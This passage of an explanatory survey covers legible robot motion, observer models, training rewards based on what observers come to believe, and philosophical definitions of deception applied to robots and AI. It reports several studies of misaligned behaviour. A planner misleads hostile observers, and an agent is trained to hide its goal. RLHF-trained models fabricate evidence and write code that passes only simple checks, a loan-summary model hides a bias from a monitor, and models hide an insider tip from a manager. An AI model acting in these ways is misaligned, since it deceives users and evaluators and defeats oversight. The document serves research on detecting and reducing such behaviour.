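If the step fits the tissue and the cup equally well, L is 0. If a person reaching for the tissue would be three times as likely to take that step as a person reaching for the cup, L is about 1.1. A larger λ gives clarity more weight. Earlier planners planned the whole path in advance, but this program recalculates at each step because the user's next move is unknown. It also takes a larger share of control when its confidence is high and it is close to the object.

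In a simulation, 20 people steered a dot towards one of two targets that lay in nearly the same direction. The program paused halfway and asked them whether the robot had understood them and which target it had inferred.

| Weight on clarity (λ) | Thought the robot had understood | Named the target it had inferred |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38% | 54% |
| 5 | 96% | 96% |
| 10 | 99% | 99% |

The right-hand column is the better test of understanding, because the researchers could check the answers against the program. Without legible motion, people did little better than chance. People found the highest setting the most intuitive, but it was no better than the middle one for collaboration. Some also found it too assertive.

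Fifteen people then used a real arm to reach for one of two small boxes 8 cm apart. With legible help, their effort, measured by how hard they pushed the joystick, fell by 27%. The average task time rose from 9.91 to 11.13 seconds because the arm no longer went straight to the box. That is probably a good trade for someone who finds a joystick tiring. For safety, the researchers didn't stop the real arm to ask what people believed, so the drop in effort is only indirect evidence that people understood the arm better.

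They also did not test what happens when the robot is confident and wrong. Its motion should then make the mistake obvious sooner, but the robot also takes more control when it is confident, so the user may have to struggle against it.

### Planning for an audience

A helpful robot can look indifferent because it has nothing to do. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (Chandra, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a robot shares an animated kitchen with a living cube of cheese. Each character may want to reach a pink or a green tile, and the robot may also want to help or hinder the cheese. Only 60% of the cheese's attempts to move succeed, but the robot can push it along. In one animation made by an ordinary planner, the robot wants to help, but the cheese is already on its tile, so the robot goes to its own tile and sits there, and a viewer can't tell it from a robot that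 doesn't care about the cheese.

Inverse planning works back from actions to goals. Inverse inverse planning starts from what the audience should conclude and chooses actions that will lead them to it. To show helping, the program looks for the script with the highest total of

P(the robot is helping | everything shown so far)

added up over every moment of the animation. The resulting robot pushes the cheese to its tile and then steps back.

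Chandra and colleagues showed animations of both kinds to 98 people and asked whether the robot was helping the cheese, hindering it or indifferent to it. Viewers could also answer that this was unclear. The table gives the share of viewers who recognised what the animation was meant to show.

| What the robot was meant to be doing | Ordinary planner | Inverse inverse planning |
|---|---|---|
| Helping | 6% | 73% |
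| Hindering | 29% | 62% |
| Ignoring the cheese | 75% | 73% |

The ordinary planner did well in the bottom row because its characters often never met, so its robots looked indifferent whatever their goals were. In the top row, the improvement from 6% to 73% exaggerates what a real robot could gain. A robot in a real kitchen can choose only its own actions, but the new program could also choose where the characters started and which of the cheese's attempts succeeded. The ordinary planner started from random positions, so some of the improvement must come from better scenes.

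### When the observer model is wrong

All these planners maximise the belief of an imagined observer, so if their model of the observer is wrong, the actions they choose in order to be understood can mislead the real one. If the commander's map did show the obstacles, the scout robot's climb over them would look like a fault or a sign that the robot had found something there.

The model can also describe the observer's reasoning correctly but leave out what the observer wants to know. In the hallway experiments by Goyal and colleagues, the robot that showed its destination used the same planning framework as the robots that showed which side they would pass on, and differed mainly in the list of intentions in its observer model. The model accounts for distraction with a parameter that, as it rises, spreads the pedestrian's belief more evenly over the listed intentions, but no setting of it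 could make up for a list that leaves out what the pedestrian wants to know.

Most of these methods assume a literal observer, but people may suspect that the robot is acting for their benefit. Once they learn that a robot exaggerates to be clear, they may read a direct path as a sign that it has a different goal, as the pragmatic observer did at the spill. Miura and Zilberstein's framework can accommodate a pragmatic observer, but a designer would have to know which kind of observer is watching.

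### The same calculation can mislead on purpose

A programmer can turn a legible planner into a deceptive one just by replacing the true goal in the score with a false one. Dragan and Srinivasa looked forward to applying their method to "purposefully ambiguous or deceptive motion". In the cups example, a robot heading for A could deliberately take the path through Q that the spill produced by accident.

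Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories*, define a path's illegibility as 1 minus its legibility. The accidental path round the spill, with a legibility of 0.42, therefore has an illegibility of 0.58. The score measures the effect on the observer and is the same whether or not anyone intended it. An investigator looking for intention would have to examine what the program was set to maximise.

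One planner handles friendly and hostile observers at once, for settings such as military operations and games. It represents each observer by a number from −1 (hostile) to 1 (friendly) and the region that observer can see. It then searches for a path that is clear to the friendly observers and misleading to the hostile ones. The path can stay out of a hostile observer's sight or, if that works better, stay in view and head for a decoy.

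This kind of deception depends on the observer not suspecting a trick. Miura and Zilberstein point out that when an agent has two possible goals and the observer expects a trick, heading for one may convince the observer that the agent wants the other. But people who have no reason to expect a trick are easy to fool. Chandra and colleagues used their method to animate a figure dragging a light box uphill as though it were heavy. They showed 35 people pairs of animations and asked which box was heavier. The box that the figure pretended to struggle with was chosen 95.7% of the time when the other box was equally light, and 68.6% of the time even when the other box was five times heavier.

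## Training agents to predict what observers will conclude

A planner has to work out what observers will believe each time the agent acts. Training can build this into the agent's habits beforehand. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out many actions, receives a number called a reward for each, and gradually shifts towards the actions that earn more. To discourage false impressions, a designer can include the observer's belief in the reward:

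reward = task success + w × log P(truth | actions seen)

P is the probability that an observer gives to the truth after watching the agent. The truth might be which cup a robot is fetching or whether a coding agent has finished. The logarithm of P is 0 when the observer is certain of the truth, and it falls ever more steeply as P shrinks. The weight w sets how much the observer's belief counts.

Suppose a robot has to reach one of two neighbouring doors, and its task success is 20 minus the number of seconds it takes. If it drives down the middle of the corridor, it takes 10 seconds, and onlookers give each door a 50% chance of being its destination. If it keeps to the side its door is on, it takes 12 seconds, but onlookers become 95% sure of the correct door.

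| Weight w | Reward for the fast, ambiguous route | Reward for the slower, clear route | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 8.0 | Fast |
| 2 | 8.6 | 7.9 | Fast |
| 5 | 6.5 | 7.7 | Clear |

The choice changes when w passes about 3.1. With w at 5, removing the last 5% of doubt adds only 0.26 points, so the robot would take at most about a quarter of a second longer to do it. But a route that left onlookers only 1% sure of the right door would lose 23 points, compared with 3.5 for the ambiguous one. The logarithm therefore penalises misleading onlookers much more than leaving them unsure.

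The hard part is finding the probability, because an agent may take 100,000 steps in training and researchers can't question a bystander after each one. They need a substitute for the bystander, and their methods differ mainly in which substitute they use.

### Learning to reveal a goal, or to hide it

Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, trained an agent without any model of an observer. The agent, which they called Alice, knew the goal. A second agent, Bob, would later have to work it out by watching. While training Alice alone, they used this reward:

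reward = task reward + β × I(action; goal | position)

I stands for mutual information, which measures how much Alice's action reveals about its goal. The program estimates it by comparing how Alice acts when it has a particular goal with how it acts on average. If two goals are equally likely and Alice always goes left for one and right for the other, its action reveals 1 bit, which is enough to identify the goal. If Alice goes the expected way nine times in ten, its action reveals about 0.53 bits, and if it acts the same way for both goals, its action reveals nothing.

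Mutual information equals the average increase in the log-probability that an ideal observer, who knows Alice's habits exactly, assigns to Alice's true goal. Alice reveals its goal when β is positive and hides it when β is negative.

In the first test, Alice had to reach one of the top corners of a five-by-five grid. With a small positive β, its first step already showed which corner it was heading for. With a small negative β, it went straight up and turned only when it had to. Signalling did not require a longer route, since Alice often had several equally short ones to choose from. With β at zero, it mixed the two habits at random, so whether it revealed its goal early depended on chance during training. Bob, which the researchers trained next, took about 30% longer to reach the goal when Alice was hiding it than when Alice was revealing it.

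In a second game, Alice could pick up a key that fitted only its own door, or hide by taking a longer route to a master key that fitted both doors. When the researchers rewarded hiding, Alice took the master key about half the time, and Bob got to the door first much less often.

However, Bob had a great deal of practice, and the researchers trained ten Bobs for each Alice and reported the best one. People who meet a robot in a lobby get no such practice, and mutual information does not measure whether they would find its signals natural. If Alice moved upwards only when its goal was on the left, an upward step would count as a perfect signal. Bob could learn this code, but a newcomer would have no reason to connect "up" with "left". Strouse and colleagues recognise that an observer may not be able to decode everything Alice reveals, and treat the information as an upper limit on what anyone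 could infer.

### Adjusting an agent after it has learned

Persiani and Hellström (2022), in *Policy Regularization for Legible Behavior*, used the general form almost exactly as written above, but applied it to agents that had already finished learning. A policy is a rule for how to act in each situation. Their agent has several, one for each thing it might be trying to do, and scores each possible action like this:

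score = expected task reward + α × log P(current policy | action, situation)

The observer model first treats all the policies as equally likely, then weights each by how probable it would have made the action. The extra term therefore matters most when the best action for the current policy would also be good for another.

To test this, Persiani and Hellström sent a simulated agent through tunnels containing obstacles and patches of four colours. The agent earned reward only from its own colour. Stepping on the other colours was harmless but suggested the wrong policy to an observer.

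| α | Share of available reward collected, own colour | The same, other colours | Tunnels completed without hitting an obstacle | Observer model's belief in the right colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 29% | 99% | 30% |
| 0.1 | 80% | 21% | 95% | 36% |
| 1 | 76% | 14% | 95% | 48% |
| 5 | 75% | 11% | 87% | 51% |

With α at zero, the observer model did little better than the 25% expected from guessing. The figures in the last column come from single steps, so an observer who remembered earlier steps could be more certain. Persiani and Hellström conclude that the agent's performance drops noticeably only when α is high. But even the smallest nonzero α raised the share of failed tunnels from 1% to 5%, which would be a serious problem for a robot in a real corridor. Raising α from 1 to 5 added only three points to the observer's belief and brought failures to 13%.

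No people took part. The observer model was a copy of the agent's own values, which amounts to assuming that onlookers know everything the agent knows. That assumption fails at the spill, where the onlooker can't see why the robot turned. A designer can give the observer model different values, but somebody has to find out what those values are.

### When training rewards approval

Developers of language models often ask observers for their opinions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare a model's answers, and a second model learns to predict their judgments. The first model is then trained to give answers that the second predicts people will judge favourably.

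Approval training rewards an agent for the reader's confidence in its answer, even when the answer is wrong. If the reader is 70% sure that a wrong answer is right, the reader assigns only a 30% probability to the truth. A more persuasive defence of that answer would raise the reward under approval training but lower it under the general form, which rewards the probability the reader assigns to the truth. The two rewards agree only when the answer is correct.

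*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect on human evaluators, using small models of the time. Thirty-five people each had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long passage, along with its argument for it. Ten students had ten minutes to judge a program, and could run it on tests they wrote themselves. The table shows how often people accepted wrong answers and programs.

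| What training rewarded | Wrong work accepted before training | Wrong work accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted judgments of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Predicted preferences of users comparing chatbots | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs that passed the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. The trained model made up more convincing evidence and kept its arguments consistent, whereas the original sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The trained model's programs were harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests, which wrong programs often passed. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the student wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but often failed the student's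 first test.

The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so careless checking doesn't explain the results. When the researchers trained models on actual correctness instead, wrong answers misled people far less often. For programs, the reward came from the two simplest tests rather than from people, because Wen and colleagues had noticed in a pilot study that evaluators tend to write two or three simple tests. The programming result therefore shows what happens when training rewards passing the checks that people usually make. The figures depend on the time limits and shouldn't be read as rates for current models.

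Nobody intended these models to mislead. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that uses a model's internal activity to identify flawed programs. It had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write such programs, but it did little better than guessing on their own model. A tool that detects deliberately trained deception may therefore miss the unintended kind.

Replacing human judges with automatic checks doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) finds that rewards based on checkable answers can also teach a model to make claims it can't support. It offers a way to predict this before training and a schedule that avoids it, which the researchers tested on small models with a synthetic task, code and school mathematics.

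### Asking for the rating later

Someone who has just talked to a shopping chatbot rates the conversation partly by how well they expect the purchase to turn out, and the chatbot has just influenced that expectation. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposed showing evaluators the consequences before asking for a rating. In this method, a simulated customer talks to the chatbot and decides what to buy. A language model then simulates what happens next, such as the customer discovering that the television lacks the required resolution.

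The simulated outcome must not depend on what the chatbot told the customer, so that the chatbot can't improve it by exaggerating a product's merits. Liang and colleagues argue that exaggerating doesn't help even when the simulation contains mistakes, because the chatbot's words don't influence the mistakes either.

One model learned from immediate ratings and another from ratings given after the outcome. A language model served as the evaluator in training, but the final comparison involved 200 people in ten shopping scenarios. The utility score was −1 for buying an unsuitable product and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable purchase, it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

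| Result with real users | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the conversation (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

Developers could miss the problem because, as the top row shows, people were about equally happy with both chatbots until they found out what they had bought. After training only on shopping, the second model also made up fewer facts in other kinds of tests, while the first did about as badly as before.

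The remedy depends on the evaluator being able to see the consequences. In the earlier example of the fixed-rate currency converter, the shop owner would see plausible sales figures and give the agent a good rating, unless the simulation included someone comparing the figures with the bank's. The method also rewards good outcomes directly but true beliefs only indirectly, so a customer could end up with a suitable television and a wrong idea of why it was suitable.

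Liang and colleagues tested only written advice, but the idea would suit movement. An evaluator would probably approve of the car's behaviour if the clip of the family at the kerb ended while the car was standing still, but another second of footage would show the car moving off as the family stepped out.

### Rewarding true beliefs in a listener

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, rewarded a model more directly for what its listener ended up believing. In one of their tasks, a seller who knows five facts about a house tries to persuade a buyer to view it. The researchers measure how far the buyer's beliefs have moved from the truth:

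belief misalignment = (distance from the truth afterwards − distance from the truth before) / number of the seller's turns

Suppose the house has no garage and the buyer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that it has one. If the seller talks about "ample room" and the buyer's estimate rises to 80%, the distance grows by 0.3, even though the seller hasn't mentioned a garage. If the seller says nothing relevant, the distance stays the same. The measure covers true but misleading remarks, like Steffi's sentence about Lewis, and doesn't depend on what the speaker intended. When 20 people rated 60 conversations for deceptiveness, their ratings correlated with this measure at 0.79, compared with 0.58 to 0.74 for four other measures.

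The researchers started with the 8-billion-parameter base version of Llama, which hasn't been trained to follow instructions. On the house task, it scored 0.42 for misalignment, on a measure rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Training against misalignment brought this down to 0.11, but task reward also fell, from 0.52 to 0.40. The seller therefore lost about a quarter of its success, which Abdulhai and colleagues don't consider a significant sacrifice. Some of that success may have depended on buyers believing false things. A simpler method, which trained the model to imitate a filtered set of conversations, reduced misalignment to 0.25 and kept task reward at 0.52.

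In the same study, ordinary instruction training, which often includes human feedback, had mixed effects. It lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's misalignment by 70% in a nutrition task. In the house task, it raised that model's misalignment by 32% and a larger model's by 235%. Approval training seems to do the most harm where a false belief would help the speaker succeed.

Other work rewards a speaker for helping listeners judge its answers. *LACIE* (2024) trains a model to express confidence so that a simulated listener accepts its right answers and rejects its wrong ones. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) applies the idea to written reasoning. Several listener models receive the first half of a speaker's reasoning and continue it. Rewarding reasoning that listeners could follow conflicted with rewarding correct answers. When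 the researchers simply added the two rewards, the correctness reward stopped improving.

All of these dialogue and reasoning methods deal only with text. The table compares the main approaches.

| Method | Tested on | What stood in for the observer in training | Tested with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information regularisation (Strouse and colleagues) | Actions in small grid games | The agent's own average habits | No |
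| Policy regularisation (Persiani and Hellström) | Actions in simulated grids and tunnels | A copy of the agent's own values | No |
| Feedback after the outcome (Liang and colleagues) | Text | A language model | Yes |
| Accurate listener beliefs (Abdulhai and colleagues) | Text | A language model | Only to check the measure |

None of these studies tested a trained agent on people who watched it act. To reward an agent based on what its actions lead people to believe, researchers would need a model that accurately predicts what people conclude from movements, pauses and silences.

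### Can a language model play the observer?

Language models are attractive for predicting what observers will conclude because their training text includes a great deal about how people interpret one another. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction*, asked GPT-4 how a human observer would see a robot's behaviour, for instance whether the observer would find its goal clear. They wrote 20 situations and checked them with 100 people. GPT-4 did very well on the plain descriptions, but its answers became unreliable when the researchers added details that should have made no difference. In one scene, the robot wears a label reading "Not a Legible robot", which should not affect the answer because the print is too small for the observer to read.

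A more recent paper, *Unveiling the Limits of Large Language Models in Inferring Pragmatic Meaning* (Eo and Lim, 2026), tests models on short conversations in which the second person answers with silence, an emoji or a described movement. For example, someone told to write ten pages of a report every day points to a broken laptop. The model must choose the best of five interpretations, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. For comparison, the test also includes indirect answers in words, such as replying "Oh, my legs hurt" to a request for help with moving house.

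| Who answered | Indirect answers in words | Answers without words |
|---|---|---|
| People | 99% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion parameters | 94% | 76% |
| OpenAI o3 | 96% | 73% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 94% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 82% | 46% |

The models averaged 67% accuracy for movements, 51% for emoji and 45% for silence. Giving the larger models a few worked examples helped, and o3 improved substantially. Asking for step-by-step reasoning had mixed effects and lowered GPT-4o's score by more than 30 points. The models date from 2025 or earlier and the human scores come from six students, so the table doesn't show whether today's best models do worse than people, or by how much.

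The kind of mistake matters as much as the score. More than half of the errors were vague descriptions, such as that the other person "shows only an action in return". An agent trained with an observer that makes such errors would learn that people infer nothing when it stops or stays silent, so it would keep giving the false impressions the training was meant to prevent.

A model could score perfectly on this test and still fail to predict how people will misread a robot. Eo and Lim told the models that both people were taking part in good faith, so every silence was meaningful. When a robot's pause has no intended meaning, the observer model needs to predict the different meanings people will mistakenly read into it. A model that is good at finding hidden messages might expect everyone to find the same one, but the people who watched Fetch get stuck gave at least four explanations.

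### Pleasing a simulation

An agent trained against a simulated observer may learn behavior that works on the simulation but doesn't help real people. LACIE reports a simple version of this problem. When the same model played speaker and listener, the listener accepted most of the answers because it would have given them itself. LACIE therefore removes the answer from the text before the listener judges it.

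*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) tested the objection with 283 people. The researchers trained copies of one small assistant that differed only in the simulated user they practised with. One simulated user was a language model told to play a person, and the other was a model fine-tuned on what real people had typed to chatbots. The assistant that practised with the role-playing model scored higher and higher with it, but real people preferred that assistant to the untrained version only 51% of the time, which is no better than chance. They preferred the assistant that practised with the fine-tuned model to the untrained version 58% of the time.

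Using a larger model as the simulated user helped when the model was fitted to human data, but not when it only role-played the user. The assistant that had practised with the role-playing model also did badly with other simulated users, so developers can test with a second simulator to catch this problem early. Suh and colleagues rewarded good answers in general, so their results apply to accurate beliefs only by analogy. But the results suggest that developers could answer the objection by building the simulated observer from records of real observers. For robots, the restaurant study by Taylor and colleagues produced suitable data, because its 300 viewers moved a slider to show what they believed at each moment.

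Simulated people also tend to be too easy to deal with. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found them wordier and more polite than real customers. About 15% of real customers' messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. An agent that seems clear to patient simulated people could still confuse a real person in a hurry.

### Different observers and the cost of being clear

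Real observers also disagree. In *Can you see how I learn?* (2025), some people who watched a robot learning a task thought its goal was to explore its surroundings, while others thought it had no goal. Simulations lose much of this variety. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compared 24 simulated users with real ones on coding and writing tasks and found a large gap in behavior. Combining simulators with different strengths narrowed the gap.

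A designer can average the reward over many kinds of observer. Suppose one action leaves half the observers 99% sure of the truth and the other half only 5% sure, while another leaves everyone at 50%. The first action gives the truth a slightly higher average probability but a lower average log-probability, −1.50 compared with −0.69. The agent would therefore leave everyone unsure rather than badly mislead half of them. This works only if the simulated observers include the people who would be misled. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) trains a language model to predict the beliefs of many different decision-makers, though equations generate those beliefs.

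Clarity can also take time, as it did for the robot in the corridor. Sometimes it takes no extra time, as in Alice's first game, and in text it can save effort. Training with several listeners generally made the speaker's reasoning somewhat shorter, and the listeners needed about 8% fewer tokens (the pieces of text that a model writes one at a time) to finish it. But the benefits may be smaller outside a simulation. In *Legible Shared Autonomy*, whose robot arm planned its clear movements as it went, users' effort fell by 47% in the simulation but by only 27% with the real arm. A designer who uses only simulated results to decide how much weight to give clarity may therefore make a robot spend more time on being clear than this saves its users.

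## Whether an unintended false impression is deception, and who is responsible

Suppose a hotel robot brings towels to guests' rooms. Before it opens its lid, it tilts its head towards the towels for two seconds because its camera needs time to refocus. Guests think it is checking their order, which it never does, and they rate these deliveries highly. The robot's software keeps the movements that get high ratings. A better camera later makes the pause unnecessary, but the robot goes on tilting its head because deliveries with the tilt still get higher ratings. Nobody at the hotel or the manufacturer knows why guests like it.

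The tilt has misled guests since the first day. Philosophers disagree about whether it has also deceived them.

### Whether deceiving requires intent

A dictionary definition of deceiving, causing someone to believe what is false, covers the tilt from the start. But this definition is so broad that, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a white object deceives people when it looks red in a certain light. Thomas Carson, Jennifer Saul and others hold that deceiving must be intentional. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan, Jonathan Adler and others think people can also deceive inadvertently or by mistake.

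Alfred Mele, another philosopher who accepts that deception can be unintentional, once told his son that the son's keys were on Mele's desk. Mele believed this, but the keys weren't there, and he says he deceived his son without intending to. Krstić (2025) argues in *A Functional Analysis of Self-Deception* that this was only a mistake, because someone who deceives succeeds at something, whereas Mele was trying to inform his son and failed. Krstić also separates mistakes from accidents, using an example from J. L. Austin. I make a mistake if I shoot your donkey because I think it is mine, but it is an accident if I aim at my donkey and hit yours because mine moves as I fire.

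Even if deception requires intent, the deceiver needn't know the truth. On one of Carson's definitions, intentionally causing a false belief that one doesn't hold oneself is enough for deception. Michael, who has no idea whether a bridge is safe, deceives Gertrude if he convinces her that it is and it turns out to be dangerous. A hotel that advertised "every order checked" without finding out what its robot did would deceive guests in the same way. Many philosophers also count deliberately maintaining a false belief as deception. If the manager realized what guests believed and kept the tilt for that reason, the hotel would be deceiving them from then on, even though the movement hadn't changed.

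### Deception as a function

Definitions that require intent are hard to apply to animals. Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* imitate the flashes of females of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that come down to mate. Biologists call this deception, although a firefly presumably has no intentions about what other fireflies believe.

Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, look for a definition that covers fireflies and people but leaves out mere errors. On their account, a behaviour or bodily feature is deceptive if its function is to misinform someone or keep them from learning something, and it does so. A thing's function is the effect that explains why it exists. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts. A person's intention can also give a behaviour its function, so ordinary lies count as deception.

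This account doesn't count pure accidents and mistakes as deception. When a capuchin monkey wrongly thinks it has seen a predator and gives an alarm call, it misleads the rest of the group. But monkeys have alarm calls because the calls have warned of real predators often enough, so the call's function is to inform.

Many biologists instead separate deception from error by requiring that the deceiver benefits and the victim loses. Artiga and Paternotte reject this requirement because people also tell white lies, some of which help the listener and harm the speaker. They found no real examples of such deception in animals and used hypothetical ones, so their objection rests mostly on the human cases.

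In *A Functional Analysis of Human Deception* (2024), Krstić extends the idea to people who deceive without intending to. The later paper on self-deception gives the example of women in Renaissance Venice who widened their pupils with an extract of belladonna, a poisonous plant, to look beautiful. According to Krstić, this worked because people's pupils widen when they look at someone they find attractive, so the women gave a false impression of sexual interest. They meant to look beautiful but didn't know that they did so by misleading people. Krstić counts this as deception because misleading people was the function of widening the pupils.

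On the functional accounts, the robot's head tilt was an accident on the first day, when it served only the camera. It became deceptive once the ratings kept it going because it misled guests. This doesn't require a long history, since Artiga and Paternotte accept that a trait can acquire a new function fairly recently, as feathers did when animals that had used them for warmth began to fly. But if a faulty update had made every robot in the chain tilt its head overnight, the tilt would be a widespread error, because it wouldn't have spread by misleading anyone.

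All this assumes that guests like the tilt *because* they think the robot is checking their order. The hotel could test this by telling a randomly chosen half of them that the tilt doesn't check anything. If the tilt no longer raised those guests' ratings, the false belief must have been responsible. If they liked it just as much, perhaps because it looks charming, the false belief would be a side effect and the tilt wouldn't be deceptive on this account. The belladonna example has the same weakness, since people may just like large pupils.

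The functional accounts are useful to engineers even if the word "deception" seems too strong. If a camera causes a misleading pause, replacing the camera removes the pause. If ratings sustain the pause, the software may relearn it after a technician deletes it, or learn something else that gives guests the same idea. The technician would have to change what the software learns from.

### Definitions written for AI

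Researchers who study AI often leave intent out of their definitions of deception because they disagree about whether models have intentions. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception*, define deception by its effects. A system's signal is deceptive if the receiver forms a belief that differs from the system's own, acts reasonably on that belief, and so benefits, or might benefit, the system. The definition is meant to avoid assumptions about the system's intentions, but it still needs some account of what the system believes.

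*AI Deception* does not count hallucinations, in which a model produces nonsense or content that its sources don't support, as deception, partly because the model gains nothing from the user's response. That reason is doubtful when a model learns from approval, since a confident fabrication can earn a good rating. Similarly, if high ratings serve the towel robot's objective, its tilt may count as deceptive from the first delivery, even though it was then only a side effect of a slow camera.

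Thormann (2026), in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, argues that definitions based on behaviour wrongly include honest mistakes. In one example, Mary's phone shows the wrong date, so she thinks it is Tuesday when it is Monday. She shows John the phone to stop him laughing at her, and he comes to believe it is Tuesday too. His false belief serves Mary's purpose, but she hasn't deceived him, because she believes it herself. A language model might similarly have picked up from internet forums the false belief that there is a seahorse emoji. If it links a user to one of those forums, it strengthens a false belief and may earn approval, but it is making an honest mistake.

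Thormann separates such cases from deception by looking at which claims guide the system's own behaviour. A system has a "generalised belief" if it is in a state that, combined with a goal, makes it act in ways that would achieve the goal if the belief were true. The system must also be able to combine different beliefs with different goals and act differently as a result. Even a thermostat qualifies, because when it measures 18 degrees and its target is 20, it turns on the heating, which would be the right thing to do if the room really were at 18.

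Strategic deception requires much more on this definition. The system must act as if a claim is false, aim to make someone else believe it, and behave as it does because it expects that behavior to achieve this aim. A thermostat can't do this because it has no internal states about anyone's beliefs. The towel robot can't either, since its software has learned only that tilting its head goes with high ratings. A robot with an observer model could deceive strategically if it tilted its head because it predicted that guests would think it was checking their towels.

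| What deception requires | Tilt on the first day | Tilt kept because of ratings | Tilt chosen so that guests will think the robot is checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| An intention to mislead | No | No | Yes, if a robot can have intentions |
| Only a false belief | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Misleading as the function | No | Yes | Yes |
| A false belief that benefits the system | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Acting on the truth while aiming to make others believe something false | No | No | Yes |

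### Why behaviour often can't settle the question

A guest at the door can't tell which column of the table applies, because the robot tilts its head the same way in all three. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes a similar problem with a dog that whines at the door as though it needs the toilet, then runs out and plays. The dog may want its owner to believe it needs the toilet, or may just have learned that whining gets it into the garden. The owner can test this by looking openly sceptical. If the dog carries on the same way, the whining is probably a habit.

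The hotel could try the same test with guests who have just read that the robot doesn't check orders. A robot that tilts its head to influence guests' beliefs would have no reason to tilt it for these guests. But a robot might also stop because it has learned that tilting earns nothing from such guests, so the test can't prove that the robot models their beliefs.

The same doubt arises with written output. Smith and colleagues discuss a model trained to summarise loan applications. The training rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe other applicants more critically, which the monitor did not detect. It might have planned to hide its bias, or it might have picked up a reflex for describing some people harshly.

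Researchers often test models in fictional scenes, where a false statement may just be part of the role the model is playing. Sometimes the scene seems to change what the model treats as true, so a statement that contradicts the model's output elsewhere may still be honest.

Varying what a model can gain from a false message gives better evidence. In *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, Taylor and Bergen (2025) had 18 models play simple two-player games in which the model chose an option and sent the other player a message. No one told the models to lie. In one version, the other player had already chosen, so a false message could no longer affect the result. All the models misreported their choices in some conditions, and they generally did so more often when it could help them. Random errors alone can't explain this pattern, but a trained habit could also respond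 to the payoffs.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) proposes separating output that looks deceptive from a process that aims to mislead. In a thought experiment, one coin flip determines whether a system will trade on inside information and another determines whether it will admit this. A quarter of the time, the system makes the trade and doesn't admit it, which looks like a cover-up even though the two flips are independent.

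Chance also affects language models' answers, because the models usually pick each word at random from a weighted list. A model can therefore give an answer to which it assigned a lower probability than the truth. To avoid this problem, Shkolnikov measured which answer two models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, favoured before either picked one. The models played a trader who had received an inside tip and had to report to a manager. Gemma's preference for hiding the tip was 33 percentage points higher when the manager didn't know about it than when the manager did, and Qwen's was 13 points higher.

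So the possibility of misleading the manager affected the models' preferences, but the effect depended heavily on how the question was worded. It was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen with positive wording, but only 8 and 1 with negative wording.

Another comparison tested where the strategy came from. Some prompts only gave the model a reason to hide the tip, while others also told it how. Adding the instructions raised Gemma's preference for hiding the tip by a further 48 points and Qwen's by 24. Shkolnikov concludes that none of the experiments shows a model with a deceptive aim of its own, because the aim could always have come from the prompt or the training data. The manager is misled either way, but the source of the aim affects who is to blame.

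### What the false impression is about

In a 2020 article on robot betrayal, the philosopher John Danaher divided robot deception into three types according to its subject. External state deception concerns the world outside the robot. Superficial state deception suggests that the robot has an ability or inner state that it lacks. Hidden state deception, which Danaher considers the most serious, conceals an ability or inner state that the robot has.

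The same division works for unintended false impressions. The hospital robot that steers around a trolley that is no longer there gives an external false impression, because it misleads people about the corridor. The towel robot's tilt gives a superficial one, because it suggests that the robot can check orders. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the hidden kind, a robot that closes its eyes as if it weren't watching while cameras elsewhere on its body can still see.

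A designer might give a robot eyelids that close only to show that it is charging, and leave a camera in its chest on for safety. Someone who undresses in front of the robot because its eyes are shut suffers a much worse intrusion than a guest who wrongly thinks a robot counted the towels. Nobody intended either false impression, so intent can't explain why one matters more.

### When a false impression becomes a fault

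People can be at fault for misleading others unintentionally. In the talk *Lying, Misleading, and Negligent Falsehood*, Saul (2021) gives the example of Fred, a public health official who remembers hearing that COVID-19 rates are falling. He announces this at a press conference without checking, and it is false. Saul calls this a negligent falsehood. Bob, a bartender who says the same thing to a friend, may not be negligent, because people don't expect a bartender to check.

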